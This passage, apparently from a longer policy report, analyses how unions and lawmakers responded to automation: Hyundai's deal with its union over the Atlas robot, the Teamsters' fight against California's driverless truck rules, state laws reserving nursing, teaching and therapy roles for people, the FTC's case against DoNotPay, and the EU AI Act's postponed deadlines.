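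*Hyundai Motor and Kia reach tentative wage deals* (Hong, 2026) gives one of the fuller accounts of the terms. Hyundai and the union agreed that technologies such as robotics and physical AI (AI that controls machines) are essential to the company's competitiveness. Hyundai will share its progress on new businesses and technologies, and the two sides will work together on productivity and improving workplace systems. Hong doesn't mention a veto, a duty to consult before a robot arrives, or a promise that no one will lose a job to robots.

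The most concrete protection is a promise to hire 500 production workers in Korea, 200 in the second half of 2027 and 300 in 2028. *Hyundai's curious compromise* (Kwon and Hwang, 2026) reports the view that the union in effect accepted faster automation in return for job security. That view seems to overstate how much security the union got. Hyundai is about to rebuild a Korean plant and an assembly line and move many staff, so it may have needed some of the new workers anyway. The World Socialist Web Site, which opposes the union's leadership from the left, says Hyundai has cut nearly 10,000 jobs in a decade. At that rate, 500 hires would make up for about six months of losses.

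It is also doubtful that the strikes won the technology clause. A week before the first stoppage, the two sides were close to agreeing on a draft clause that apparently included a promise of consultation, which is missing from the final terms as reported. The strikes seem to have had more effect on pay. At the start of August, Hyundai was offering 89,000 won a month in base pay and a performance bonus of 350 percent plus 10 million won, and it improved both offers that month.

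Kia, Hyundai's sister company, plans to use Atlas in its American factories from 2029. Kia's union settled without striking, on the same day as Hyundai's. Its members got the same rise in base pay and the same total bonuses, 400 percent plus 12.7 million won. They also got a separate accord on job security, under which the company and union will respond jointly to changes in the industry. Kia may simply have copied terms that Hyundai's workers had lost wages striking for. But Hong's account of the Kia accord does not mention a promise to share information, so that may be the only term on robots that Hyundai's union won and Kia's did not.

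Hyundai's members approved the deal on August 31, with 61.55 percent of voters in favor. That was 48.4 percent of the whole membership, the base used for the 86 percent figure from June. World Socialist Web Site interprets the result as a sign of significant opposition, but it was not unusual for this union. An earlier deal passed with 58.8 percent, according to asiae.co.kr's *Hyundai Motor Company Reaches Uncontested Labor-Management Agreement*, and under that deal the union accepted the introduction from 2026 of hypercasting, a way of casting large sections of a car body in one piece. Because the union had already agreed in advance to a major new production method, it was unlikely to keep robots out permanently.

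### What shared information could do in 2028

Hyundai will use Atlas in Georgia first, so its Korean workers could learn from the robot's first months there before it reaches them. Suppose Hyundai puts 50 robots on sequencing in March 2028, and by September the plant employs 30 fewer people to sort parts and has recorded four injuries near the robots. A Korean union that saw those figures in October could ask for retraining places and safety barriers before Hyundai ordered any robots for its main Korean plant in Ulsan. If the union first saw the figures when the robots were delivered to Ulsan, Hyundai would already have spent the money on them.

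Information would also help the union correct its own forecasts. In January it based its case on an estimate of upkeep and a guess about Hyundai's intentions. Real figures on speed, breakdowns and staffing could show that the danger was closer than members thought, or that it was a different one, such as lost overtime. A union that revises its warnings to reflect such figures is less likely to lose credibility through a false alarm.

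The promise could matter more when combined with a South Korean labor law that took effect in 2026. Under that law, Darth Sahara reports, company decisions that could substantially change working conditions may become subject to collective bargaining. A union can use that right only if it hears of a decision in time. The existing collective agreement, which the union cited in January, may also give it a claim to talks. Hyundai has also said it will discuss any expansion of Atlas to other sites with workers' representatives.

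Under this clause, though, the union could receive a complete and honest plan for replacing 2,000 of its members and have no power to delay it. The clause also would not stop Hyundai from building more cars in Georgia and fewer in Ulsan, a shift the union said in January it expected. Korean workers could then lose their jobs to Atlas even if no robots entered a Korean plant.

The reported terms also lack much of what would make the promise enforceable. They set no deadline for telling the union about a project, and they don't specify whether reporting "progress" means sharing injury records and staffing plans or just giving a presentation. They include no penalty if Hyundai says too little, whereas the actors can take a studio to arbitration and seek damages. They give regulators and the public no access to information, so wider oversight would depend on what the union was able and willing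 to share.

The union also made a concession by agreeing that robotics is essential to Hyundai's future. In 2028 the company can quote that statement against any attempt to keep Atlas out. But the concession may help the union with politicians, because a signed statement in favor of robots makes it hard to call its members Luddites. It also narrows the later argument to the terms for introducing robots, where a well-informed union can contribute the most.

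Hyundai and the union will resume collective bargaining over the postponed bonus in 2027, before Atlas is due to start work in Georgia. The union could use those talks to ask for a notice period, a list of the data it must receive and a way to enforce both. It would have to decide how much of the bonus it was willing to give up in return.

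## Truck and taxi drivers against driverless vehicles

Hyundai's Korean workers may have years before a humanoid robot can do their jobs, and California's truck drivers were in a similar position when they began their campaign. In 2023 the Teamsters, a union that represents many American truck drivers, sponsored a bill to keep a person in every heavy autonomous truck in California. Driverless trucks now carry freight in Texas, where Aurora Innovation opened a service between Dallas and Houston in May 2025, according to Sina Auto, which relayed a TechCrunch report.

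Lockridge (2026), in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*, reports that Aurora expected to have 200 driverless trucks running by the end of 2026, and that the trucking company Hirschbach had ordered 500. Aurora's main selling point is that its trucks can drive around the clock, while the law limits a human driver's hours. Two hundred trucks is a tiny fleet, but Hirschbach presumably expects its 500 to cost less than drivers. Another customer, Value Truck, plans to use Aurora on two long routes and move its own drivers to local freight. The lead time between the backlash and trucks that can do the job may therefore have been only three or four years on long highway routes, and it has probably not ended on local routes.

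### Two bills and two vetoes

The 2023 bill, AB 316, would have required a human safety driver in autonomous trucks over 10,000 pounds for at least five years. According to La (2023), it would also have required manufacturers to report within 10 days any collision that caused death, injury or property damage, and to file an annual report. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023) reports that 105 legislators voted for the bill and six against, despite opposition from driverless technology companies and business groups.

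The bill was meant to limit what California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could allow later. At first it would have changed nothing on the road, because the state already barred heavy autonomous vehicles, even for tests. Many legislators distrusted the DMV. San Francisco's fire chief had complained that robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews, and the DMV had spent more than two years investigating whether Tesla's name "Full Self-Driving" misled customers, without reaching a result.

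Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In *AB 316 Veto Message*, Newsom (2023) called it unnecessary because the DMV already had the power to regulate these trucks and was preparing new rules. He also told the state's labor agency to lead talks in 2024 on limiting the harm to jobs. The bill had passed with well over the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, but the Legislature let the veto stand.

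Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, who had introduced the bill, tried again in 2024 with AB 2286. Land Line's *California governor again rejects limitation on autonomous trucks* (2024) reports that the new human-operator requirement would have lasted until at least 2030. According to *2024*, a bill summary by the California air regulator CARB, the DMV would also have had to report to the Legislature on how the trucks affected public safety and transport jobs. The report would have been due by 2030 or five years after testing began, whichever came later.

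Newsom vetoed this bill too, for partly different reasons. In *AB 2286 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) pointed out that 35 jurisdictions had authorized tests of heavy autonomous vehicles and that only California actively prohibited them. By then, the DMV had published draft rules for comment. He added that his office had offered several rounds of amendments, which the bill's backers did not accept.

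The industry called the first bill a ban, which Aguiar-Curry called a "disheartening mischaracterization". She was right that companies could have tested trucks with a person on board, which was more than California allowed at the time. But a company saves no wages if it has to pay an operator to ride in the truck, and if the operator has to stay alert, the truck presumably can't drive through the night either. The bills would have let companies develop driverless trucks in California but kept the trucks from competing with drivers there.

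### What the 2026 rules require

The California DMV formally proposed its rules in April 2025, revised them twice and adopted them on April 28, 2026. According to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a truck company must test for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one before it may apply to deploy its trucks commercially.

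The law firm Covington (2026) explains that at least 200,000 of those million miles must be in California. Ten trucks that each covered 400 miles a day would drive that far in only 50 days, and a company with a Texas fleet could apparently do the rest there. The paperwork may take longer. For each permit, the company must submit a safety case, a document that explains how the vehicle works and gives evidence of its safety in at least 14 areas. The federal government has only encouraged companies to publish safety assessments, and companies have mostly responded with general descriptions.

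Before granting a deployment permit, the DMV must notify the public and be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. The rules don't define that phrase, just as the actors' contract doesn't define "significant additional value", but the DMV can decide what its phrase means without an arbitrator. It can refuse or revoke a permit, or limit a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather its vehicles may drive.

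Companies must also report collisions, miles driven, system failures and hard braking. Since July 2026, police officers who see a driverless vehicle break a traffic law have been able to issue a notice to its manufacturer, which has 72 hours to respond. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and order their vehicles out of an emergency zone within two minutes of being told to. Heavy driverless trucks may not carry dangerous goods that require a warning placard. They may use roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less only on a direct route between places such as warehouses and fuel stations.

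None of the duties that Covington and the DMV describe concerns drivers' jobs. Under the rules, a trucking company that replaces its drivers does not have to warn them, retrain them or tell the state how many have left, though general laws on mass layoffs may require some notice.

Kodiak AI received a permit on August 13, 2026, to test autonomous trucks in California, according to Truckers News' *Kodiak receives permit for autonomous truck testing in California* (2026). Aurora received one at about the same time, and these were the state's first for heavy trucks. By late September, Kodiak was hauling produce between Fresno and Los Angeles with a safety driver at the wheel, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Hauls Produce in California Autonomous Truck Pilot* (2026).

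### What the campaign changed

The campaign's clearest effect was delay. *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) attributes California's long ban partly to union objections about jobs. The ban lasted 31 months after the first veto, while the California companies Aurora and Kodiak built their businesses in Texas.

The campaign had much less visible influence on the content of the rules. Like the vetoed bills, the rules require a human on board, but only in the first stage of testing. The DMV already required safety drivers in experimental vehicles in 2023. The rules also expand collision reports, which both bills had sought. The power to clear vehicles from an emergency zone comes from a separate 2024 law, AB 1777, which passed the year after the San Francisco fire chief's complaints. Emergency crews may therefore have influenced the rules more than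 truck drivers did.

Several changes made after public comment favored the companies. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department dropped a plan to make truck companies list every route they would use because the companies objected to the burden. It also stopped requiring a report each time a test driver switched off the autonomous system, and now asks only about takeovers caused by a system failure. The 2024 draft had confined heavy trucks to roads with speed limits of 50 miles per hour or more, whereas the final rules restrict only the slowest roads. The DMV kept that restriction for safety around schools and in residential neighborhoods.

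The bill's backers might have gained more by accepting Newsom's amendments. He didn't say what they were, so this is a guess, but even a weak law with a mandatory jobs report would have given the union something the rules lack. But the backers had 105 votes and some reason to think they could get the whole requirement. They ended up with no law, and the agency they distrusted wrote the rules.

### The lawsuit of August 2026

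Teamsters California sued the DMV on August 5, eight days before Kodiak got its permit. California agencies must prepare a detailed economic assessment of any "major" regulation. Teamsters California (2026) mainly argues that the DMV avoided this by using a shorter process meant for rules with less than $50 million in costs or benefits in their first year.

Riquelmy reports in *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks* that the DMV put the cost at $5.8 million, about a ninth of the threshold, while the union puts direct costs at nearly $288 million, almost six times the threshold. With indirect costs, the union's total is nearly $576 million.

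The union's figure is based on what truck companies would spend on buildings, trucks, test drivers and technicians when they enter California, not on lost wages. To get a study of job losses, the union therefore has to show that the rules will bring a lot of investment, including some new jobs. The first-year test is a weakness in the law. It can't detect the loss of driving jobs, because every truck has a safety driver that year. A technology that displaces people slowly could avoid the assessment altogether.

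The same timing explains the DMV's forecast that the rules would eliminate no jobs, which the union calls outrageous. That forecast is plausible for 2026 but hard to defend for 2032, since companies buy driverless trucks largely so they need fewer drivers. Labor's forecasts are not very precise either. In 2023 the head of the California Labor Federation said removing drivers would eliminate 250,000 jobs. The lawsuit refers to more than 200,000 semi-truck drivers, while *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026) attributes a figure of around 400,000 to the union. None of these forecasts includes a year, which makes it hard to show that the union raised a false alarm but gives the state little help in deciding when drivers will need retraining.

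R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026) concedes that the complaint about the missing study may have merit, but objects that the union wants a return to the ban instead of the study. Riquelmy reports, however, that the union also asked the judge to declare the rules "major", which would oblige the state to complete an assessment. The union does want the judge to set the rules aside, so California would again bar heavy driverless trucks in the meantime.

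R Street also accuses the Teamsters of using talk of safety to hide an argument about jobs, but the union makes that argument openly. Its announcement of the lawsuit calls the trucks "an existential threat to the livelihoods" of members. R Street's comparison with the early Teamsters, who drove horses and then learned to drive motor vehicles, is flawed because a motor truck still needed a driver.

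The union also says that Xavier Becerra, a candidate for governor in 2026, committed to reversing the rules if elected. The governor appoints the director of the DMV, and the department can rewrite its own rules without a vote of the Legislature, so the rules are easier to undo than the human-operator bills would have been.

### Robotaxis that already carry passengers

Taxi drivers are reacting to a service that already runs in other cities. *New York Governor Hochul pulls robotaxi pilot expansion proposal* (Reuters, February 2026) reported that Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, was giving about 400,000 driverless rides a week in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin, Atlanta and elsewhere. Many passengers are evidently happy to ride without a driver, but ridership doesn't show whether a robotaxi costs less to run than a taxi, because Alphabet can afford losses while it expands.

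The statements on each side are weak evidence of how safe the service is. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Reuters that autonomous vehicles were "already driving down accident rates", but offered no numbers. Opponents can point to a federal investigation that began after a Waymo vehicle struck a girl near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. She had run into the street from behind a double-parked car and suffered minor injuries. One collision can't establish a rate for a service of this size. A fair comparison would need injuries per million miles for Waymo and for human drivers on the same streets. Stanford HAI, as mentioned earlier, considered the early safety records promising.

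Boston's city councilors considered restricting self-driving cars before Waymo offered rides there. Bloomberg Law's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025) describes a proposed ordinance that would keep the cars from operating until the city had studied their effect on ride-share drivers' jobs and set up permits. Each car would then still need a human safety operator able to intervene, even if the study found that robotaxis eliminated no jobs. If the councilors wanted the evidence to guide them, they would have done better to decide on that requirement after the study.

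New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial robotaxis in smaller cities outside New York City, then withdrew the proposal on February 19, 2026. Her spokesperson said it lacked support, including in the legislature. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents 28,000 drivers, praised the withdrawal. Waymo could test in New York City only with a trained specialist at the wheel and could not sell driverless rides. Its test permit was due to expire on March 31 unless the authorities extended it.

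By May 2026, bills to widen the use of autonomous vehicles had stalled in at least eight states, including New York, Virginia, Oregon and Maryland, according to Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026). Groups tied to the Teamsters and to the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, had campaigned against such bills over job losses, road safety and local control.

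In Massachusetts the dispute took place largely out of public view. Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, relays a November 30 Boston Globe report about a provision in the governor's economic development bill that would have legalized driverless ride services. In the spring, the state's economic development secretary met with labor leaders, including leaders of the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 gig workers. The governor's office then dropped the provision. Wilkins treats this as a rare success for drivers, but Bloomberg Government's count suggests it was fairly typical.

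Whether these campaigns were premature depends on which city is considered. Robotaxis were not yet competing with drivers in Boston or Buffalo, but anyone could ride in one in Phoenix. New York's drivers therefore had much better evidence than California's truck drivers did in 2023. They could know that the cars worked, and mainly had to guess when and in what numbers they would arrive.

### Did the opposition fade?

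Drivers' opposition did not weaken as driverless vehicles improved, which suggests that they objected to more than bad driving. Their two grounds, safety and jobs, stayed largely the same between 2023 and 2026. In 2023 Lorena Gonzalez Fletcher, the labor federation's head, called driverless trucks dangerous and promised to fight so that "robots do not replace human drivers" (Fortune, 2023). When the DMV adopted its rules in April 2026, Teamsters California called the decision reckless and said it would keep fighting for good jobs and safe roads.

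The legal argument did change. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) describes the union's case as procedural rather than technological. But this probably has more to do with the court than with the union's beliefs. Legislators can require a human operator just to protect jobs. A judge generally can't strike down a rule for that reason, but can if the agency skipped a required study. After losing twice with the governor, the union had to make an argument a court could accept.

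Better software weakens the safety objection but puts drivers' jobs at greater risk, so a union that makes both arguments will have a reason to object at every stage. Drivers can sincerely fear that driverless trucks are unsafe today and that better ones will take their jobs in five years, though critics may find the union's continued objections suspicious.

The New York drivers' statement fits this account. The alliance said that drivers had already won minimum pay, a cap on vehicles and unemployment benefits from the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft, and were ready to "stand up to Waymo". The statement did not mention crashes. Drivers who have fought over pay for years have little reason to drop their opposition even if robotaxis become safer.

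The California demands may have hardened. The two bills had time limits (five years and 2030), and the second called for a report on safety and jobs, so its backers were at least open to reconsidering with evidence. In 2026 the union cited a poll in which four in five California voters supported a law to keep a human operator in self-driving trucks "at all times". The union did not name the pollster, and voters were presumably thinking of the trucks they had heard about, not trucks with a long safety record. The earlier survey by Friis and Riley suggests that some of this support would disappear if people believed the machine was better.

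A good test would be to compare Phoenix, where Waymo operates, with Boston, where it doesn't. If people in Phoenix have become more relaxed about robotaxis than people in Boston, then public opposition depends partly on how well the cars perform. If taxi drivers in Phoenix have not become more relaxed, then their opposition does not depend on performance. Waymo says it hears from thousands of New Yorkers who have tried its cars elsewhere and want them at home. This hints at a split between the public and drivers, though Waymo has a commercial interest in making that claim.

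### Does blocking permission also block oversight?

California's rules allowing driverless trucks also gave the state safety cases, collision data, traffic notices and the power to shrink a fleet. Opponents who defeat such a law also block the oversight it could have brought, so the drivers' victories in other states may leave regulators there with less information and fewer powers when robotaxis arrive.

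The strength of the argument depends on what the law allows if no bill passes. In New York, Waymo may not sell driverless rides, so if a bill fails, that ban stays in place and there are no passenger trips to report on. In a state with no law on driverless vehicles, a company might be free to operate under ordinary traffic rules, and blocking a bill would then prevent its duties from taking effect without stopping the cars. The federal government would still require crash reports and compliance with vehicle safety standards, but not a safety case. Jenkins (2026), in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, notes that states are writing the rules for trucks in the absence of federal regulation. A federal law that overrode the states would change this calculation, because a state without its own rules would have none to defend.

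The Teamsters' lawsuit could tighten oversight of driverless trucks while loosening it for robotaxis, because the regulations it asks the judge to set aside cover both. If the union won everything it asked for, heavy driverless trucks would be banned again. Robotaxis would return to the older, looser rules, and Waymo could avoid the compulsory safety case, even though the union cites the dangers of Waymo's cars as a reason for the lawsuit. The power to clear emergency zones would presumably survive because it rests on a statute. The judge could also strike down only the parts on trucks.

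Those who favor keeping a ban have a good reply: it gives the state time. Nobody in California lost a job to a driverless truck, or was hit by one, while the state barred them. Meanwhile, the state could learn from Texas without taking the risk itself. It could also gather evidence from the 35 jurisdictions that Newsom cited as a reason to catch up. Texas highway crash figures should apply fairly well to California's highways, but less well to its ports and mountain roads.

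California made poor use of the years its ban gave it to study what would happen to its truck drivers. Newsom ordered talks about jobs for 2024, but when the DMV proposed its rules in April 2025, it said, according to the union, that they were unlikely to eliminate any jobs. The union is now suing to get such a study. If driverless vehicles turn out to be safer than human drivers, a ban will also have left people to be hurt in crashes that the vehicles would have avoided. Kovacevich made this argument against Hochul's decision.

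Boston's councilors wanted a jobs study before any autonomous cars operated, when researchers would have to guess how well the cars worked. AB 2286 would have allowed at least five years of testing first. California's first stage of testing would be a better time, because trucks are then carrying real freight with a person still at the wheel. Researchers could record how often that person takes over, how many hours the truck runs and what a trip costs, before anyone is replaced. The DMV's decision to stop collecting reports of every takeover is therefore a loss. The DMV found that the reports gave little insight into safety, and it may be right, but they could have helped to show how soon a truck could run without a driver.

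The Massachusetts drivers kept robotaxis out of the bill, but reports mention no study, data or promise about what will happen next time. The state's economic development secretary said only that the conversations would continue. In those conversations, drivers could ask for something like the cap on vehicles and minimum pay that New York's drivers won after Uber and Lyft arrived. A similar cap on robotaxis, raised in steps as crash and job figures came in, would let some cars onto the road without letting the company decide how many. California's DMV can already limit a fleet in this way, but only for public safety.

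## Laws that reserved work for humans in advance

California's truck bills failed, but three states have reserved other kinds of work for people. A 2024 California law requires a qualified person to be in charge of community college teaching. In 2025, Oregon passed a law that protects a list of nursing job titles, and Illinois passed one that forbids software to provide therapy at all. As AI improves, the differences in what these laws restrict will probably matter more than when they passed.

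### Oregon's list of titles

Travis Nelson, a nurse and a Democratic member of Oregon's House, introduced a bill on nursing titles in January 2025. Jefferson Public Radio (2025) reported that nurses had become anxious after a technology company announced a $9-an-hour AI program to do work normally done by nurses paid ten times as much. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Oregon bill would ban AI nurses*, AI had not yet taken on nursing duties in the United States, but some companies were developing tools that could replace nurses.

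Nelson's original bill would have barred any "nonhuman entity" from using the title "nurse" or similar titles. In May the state Senate replaced that wording with a fixed list. The Oregon Legislature's *House Bill 2748* (2025) lists eight titles and their abbreviations, including registered nurse, nurse practitioner and certified nursing assistant, but not the word "nurse" on its own.

Another section of the Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 678* (2025), the state's nursing law, does restrict the plain title "nurse", but the restriction applies only to an "individual" without the right degree and license. A company could therefore argue that it may sell an "AI nurse" in Oregon as long as it doesn't call the product a registered nurse. The state might answer with a rule from 1957 that no person may practice nursing or offer to do so without a license. If a court agrees that this rule covers a company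 selling software, it protects far more of nurses' work than the new rule does.

The new section sets no penalty of its own, but the nursing law has general provisions on civil penalties. In the *HB 2748 Staff Measure Summary* for the Senate's health committee, Dietz (2025) expected the bill to have no fiscal impact, so the state evidently did not plan to hire inspectors. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and it is unclear whether anyone has enforced it.

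The law does help patients. House members had discussed the risk that AI would confuse patients, according to *HB 2748 Staff Measure Summary* (Nieubuurt, 2025). A patient who sees "RN" beside a name in a chat window should now be able to assume that the name belongs to a licensed human, which is equally useful whether the software is excellent or poor. But the law addresses only the symbolic threat to nurses, since a hospital could still give the $9 program the same work under a different name.

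### California's instructor of record

The Faculty Association of California Community Colleges sponsored a bill in 2024 because its members worried about AI's growing abilities in academic settings. Chatbots could by then explain a topic and comment on an essay, but running a course also means planning it, noticing which students have stopped coming, and being accountable for the grades.

The bill originally would have banned colleges from using AI to replace faculty in teaching students and interacting with them regularly. It would have allowed AI only as a "peripheral tool" for work such as course development, assessment and tutoring. Some legislators would not support an explicit ban, according to the association's president, Wendy Brill-Wynkoop. The April 17 version, in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2024), instead requires the "instructor of record" for each course to be a person who meets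 the minimum qualifications for faculty.

That change made the bill easy to support. Inside Higher Ed reported that the legislature passed it unanimously, and Newsom signed it in July. Nelson's bill also passed easily in the Oregon House, by 53 votes to 4. Neither law took anything away from an existing business, which is an advantage of legislating early. For the same reason, the votes are weak evidence of how firmly legislators would defend the rules against an industry that wanted them repealed.

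The final wording leaves a large gap. Government Technology's *CA to Bar Community Colleges from Replacing Profs With AI* pointed out that it does not address the use of AI for grading or tutoring. A college could name one qualified historian as instructor of record for 40 sections of 30 students each, then let software teach and grade all 1,200 students. The college would appear to comply unless another rule on class size or student contact prevented this. The original bill would have barred the arrangement because the software would be doing the teaching.

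The rule also seems to depend on ordinary college administration for enforcement. The legislative record lists no appropriation and no required fiscal committee review, and its digest mentions no fine.

California's unions have nonetheless extended the approach to other schools. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists two laws that Newsom signed in September 2026. One bars the California State University system from replacing faculty with AI, and the other requires public school employees and contractors to be people.

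### Illinois's ban on a task

The Illinois General Assembly went much further with *Public Act 104-0054*, which bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. A therapist may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect a client's emotions or mental state, or communicate therapeutically with a client in any form. AI may produce a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it.

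The act does allow a therapist to use AI for scheduling, billing and record-keeping. If the software works from a recording or transcript of a session, the client must first learn what the AI is for and agree in writing. Accepting a general terms-of-use page doesn't count as consent.

Barbara Hernandez, a state representative who championed the Illinois bill, compared chatbot therapy to being treated for stomach pain by someone or something pretending to be a doctor. She said this was already "the reality" for many patients, according to the Illinois House Democrats (2025). Illinois acted less far in advance than Oregon, because chatbots could already hold conversations that resembled therapy. It was still unclear whether they did so safely and well.

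Hernandez objected to care from unqualified providers, which is an argument about performance. But the law she supported works like an objection in principle, because no evidence about performance can make treatment by a chatbot legal. If a trial gave 400 people with mild depression either a therapist or a chatbot, and both groups recovered equally well, an Illinois clinic still couldn't let the chatbot treat anyone, even if a therapist read every transcript. The legislature would have to change the act, which has no expiry date and no scheduled review.

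The act may also fail to cover much of what worries its supporters. It exempts self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy, and it defines therapeutic communication as taking place in a "clinical or professional setting". Someone who tells a general-purpose chatbot about a divorce isn't in such a setting. The department that enforces the act could argue that these conversations are still covered, because the act defines therapy broadly enough to include services that "improve" mental health. If that argument fails, the act will restrict a cautious clinic that supervises its chatbot more than a company that leaves its chatbot unsupervised and doesn't claim to offer therapy.

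The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation, after a hearing. The act doesn't define a single violation, so an app that held 500 forbidden conversations might owe up to $10,000 if the whole service counts as one violation, or up to $5 million if each conversation does. The department may investigate any suspected violation, but the act doesn't require it to publish what it finds, so outsiders can't easily tell how much it has used this power.

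### The robot lawyer and the duty to prove claims

Licensing laws already reserved legal practice for lawyers before AI. In 2023 the American company DoNotPay planned to have its chatbot advise a defendant in a courtroom, but dropped the plan after warnings about unauthorized practice. Existing law was enough to stop the plan, so nobody found out how well the chatbot would have done.

DoNotPay started in 2015 by helping people fight traffic tickets. It later claimed that customers could use it to sue for assault without a lawyer, and that it could "generate perfectly valid legal documents", according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. In September 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices in the United States, alleged that the company had never tested whether its "AI lawyer" performed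 as well as a human one, and had not hired or retained any lawyers to check the quality of its work.

The FTC also objected to a glowing quotation on the company's website that was credited to the Los Angeles Times. Gizmodo reported that the quotation came from a site where high school students post their own articles.

DoNotPay settled, so no court ruled on these allegations. The FTC approved the final order unanimously in January 2025. The company had to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has enough evidence. According to the FTC's summary of the case, this restriction also covers claims about replacing any professional service.

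The order differs from a ban because DoNotPay can still sell a robot lawyer if it proves its claims about the software. The company could, for example, give 200 disputes to both its software and practicing lawyers, and have other lawyers grade the documents without knowing which ones the software wrote. If the software did as well as the lawyers, DoNotPay could say so in its advertisements. A rule against unauthorized practice would still apply to the software after that result.

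Under a ban, whoever wants the machine allowed has to persuade a legislature, whereas the FTC's approach requires the company to produce evidence about its own product. That evidence would also help a regulator judge when the lead time is ending.

However, this approach takes effect late, since some customers had been paying for more than three years before the order. It also depends on what the seller promises. A company that calls its product a "writing helper" may never have to test it against a lawyer, whatever customers use it for. Finally, the approach does not protect lawyers' jobs once the product works, because its purpose is to stop firms from deceiving customers.

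### The EU's early law and its late duties

The EU AI Act came more from concerns about product safety and fundamental rights than from labor backlash. It is still a good test of early rules because the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release.

The draft sorted AI systems mainly by use. Software for screening job applicants would count as high-risk and be subject to strict duties, while a spam filter would be subject to almost none. A general-purpose model has no single use. It can rank job applicants or write a poem, and its developer may not know about either. Legislators therefore added to the draft a separate set of duties for developers of such models before the act was signed in June 2024. If they had finished two years earlier, they would have had to amend a law already in force.

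The act's added rules presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must then test the model for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The threshold is easy to check but only loosely related to a model's ability. By a common rule of thumb, the number of training operations is about six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of text) it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold, while one with 120 billion parameters and the same number of tokens takes 1.08 × 10²⁵, which is above it, though users might not notice any difference. The Commission can adjust the threshold without a new act, so a badly chosen number would do less harm.

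Most of the duties for high-risk AI systems had not yet begun when the European Union postponed them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the main deadline. According to the National Law Review, the systems given more time include those used in employment and education.

| Duties under the AI Act | Original date | Date now in force |
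|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems sold on their own, including those used in employment | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| New bans on AI that generates non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

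One reason for the delay was that companies still lacked the technical standards and guidelines they needed to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Legislators had described the high-risk uses well enough, but the bodies that had to turn the duties for those uses into concrete procedures weren't ready in time. Critics of early rules usually predict a different failure, in which the rules don't fit the technology.

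The act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them, but the amendment postponed that duty by 16 months, to December 2027. The act's ban on using AI to infer emotions at work, which has medical and safety exceptions, needed no technical standards and was not postponed. It has applied since February 2025. The amendment also gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

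### California's workplace bills of 2026

California's unions took a different approach in 2026: most of the main bills they backed regulate what an employer does to its workers, whatever software it uses. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that the unions won seven of the nine bills on their list. Newsom vetoed two others, which would have protected health care workers.

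The best known of these laws, California's SB 947, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss anyone. If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with other relevant information, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Governor Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in October 2025. Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reported that he shared its author's concerns but found the proposed rules overly broad.

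SB 951 requires employers to disclose, in the notice they must already give before large layoffs, when AI or other automation wholly or substantially caused the job losses by replacing or automating the work. According to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, the 60-day notice period, the penalties and the size of layoff that triggers a notice stay the same. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed both bills because of compliance costs and possible penalties.

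Two more laws limit surveillance. AB 1331 generally prohibits it in workplace bathrooms, and AB 1883 restricts AI tools that infer workers' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems. Johnson spoke to Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the health care company Kaiser Permanente and has struggled with software that scores her empathy because her voice is hoarse. Her complaint is about a system already in use, so writing a rule about it didn't require predicting whether AI would one day replace her.

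Other new laws keep a person in charge of particular decisions. Doctors and other licensed providers may use their own judgment when AI is part of a patient's care. Lawyers may not fully hand over core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). If a customer asks for a human representative, the business must connect them to one within 15 minutes.

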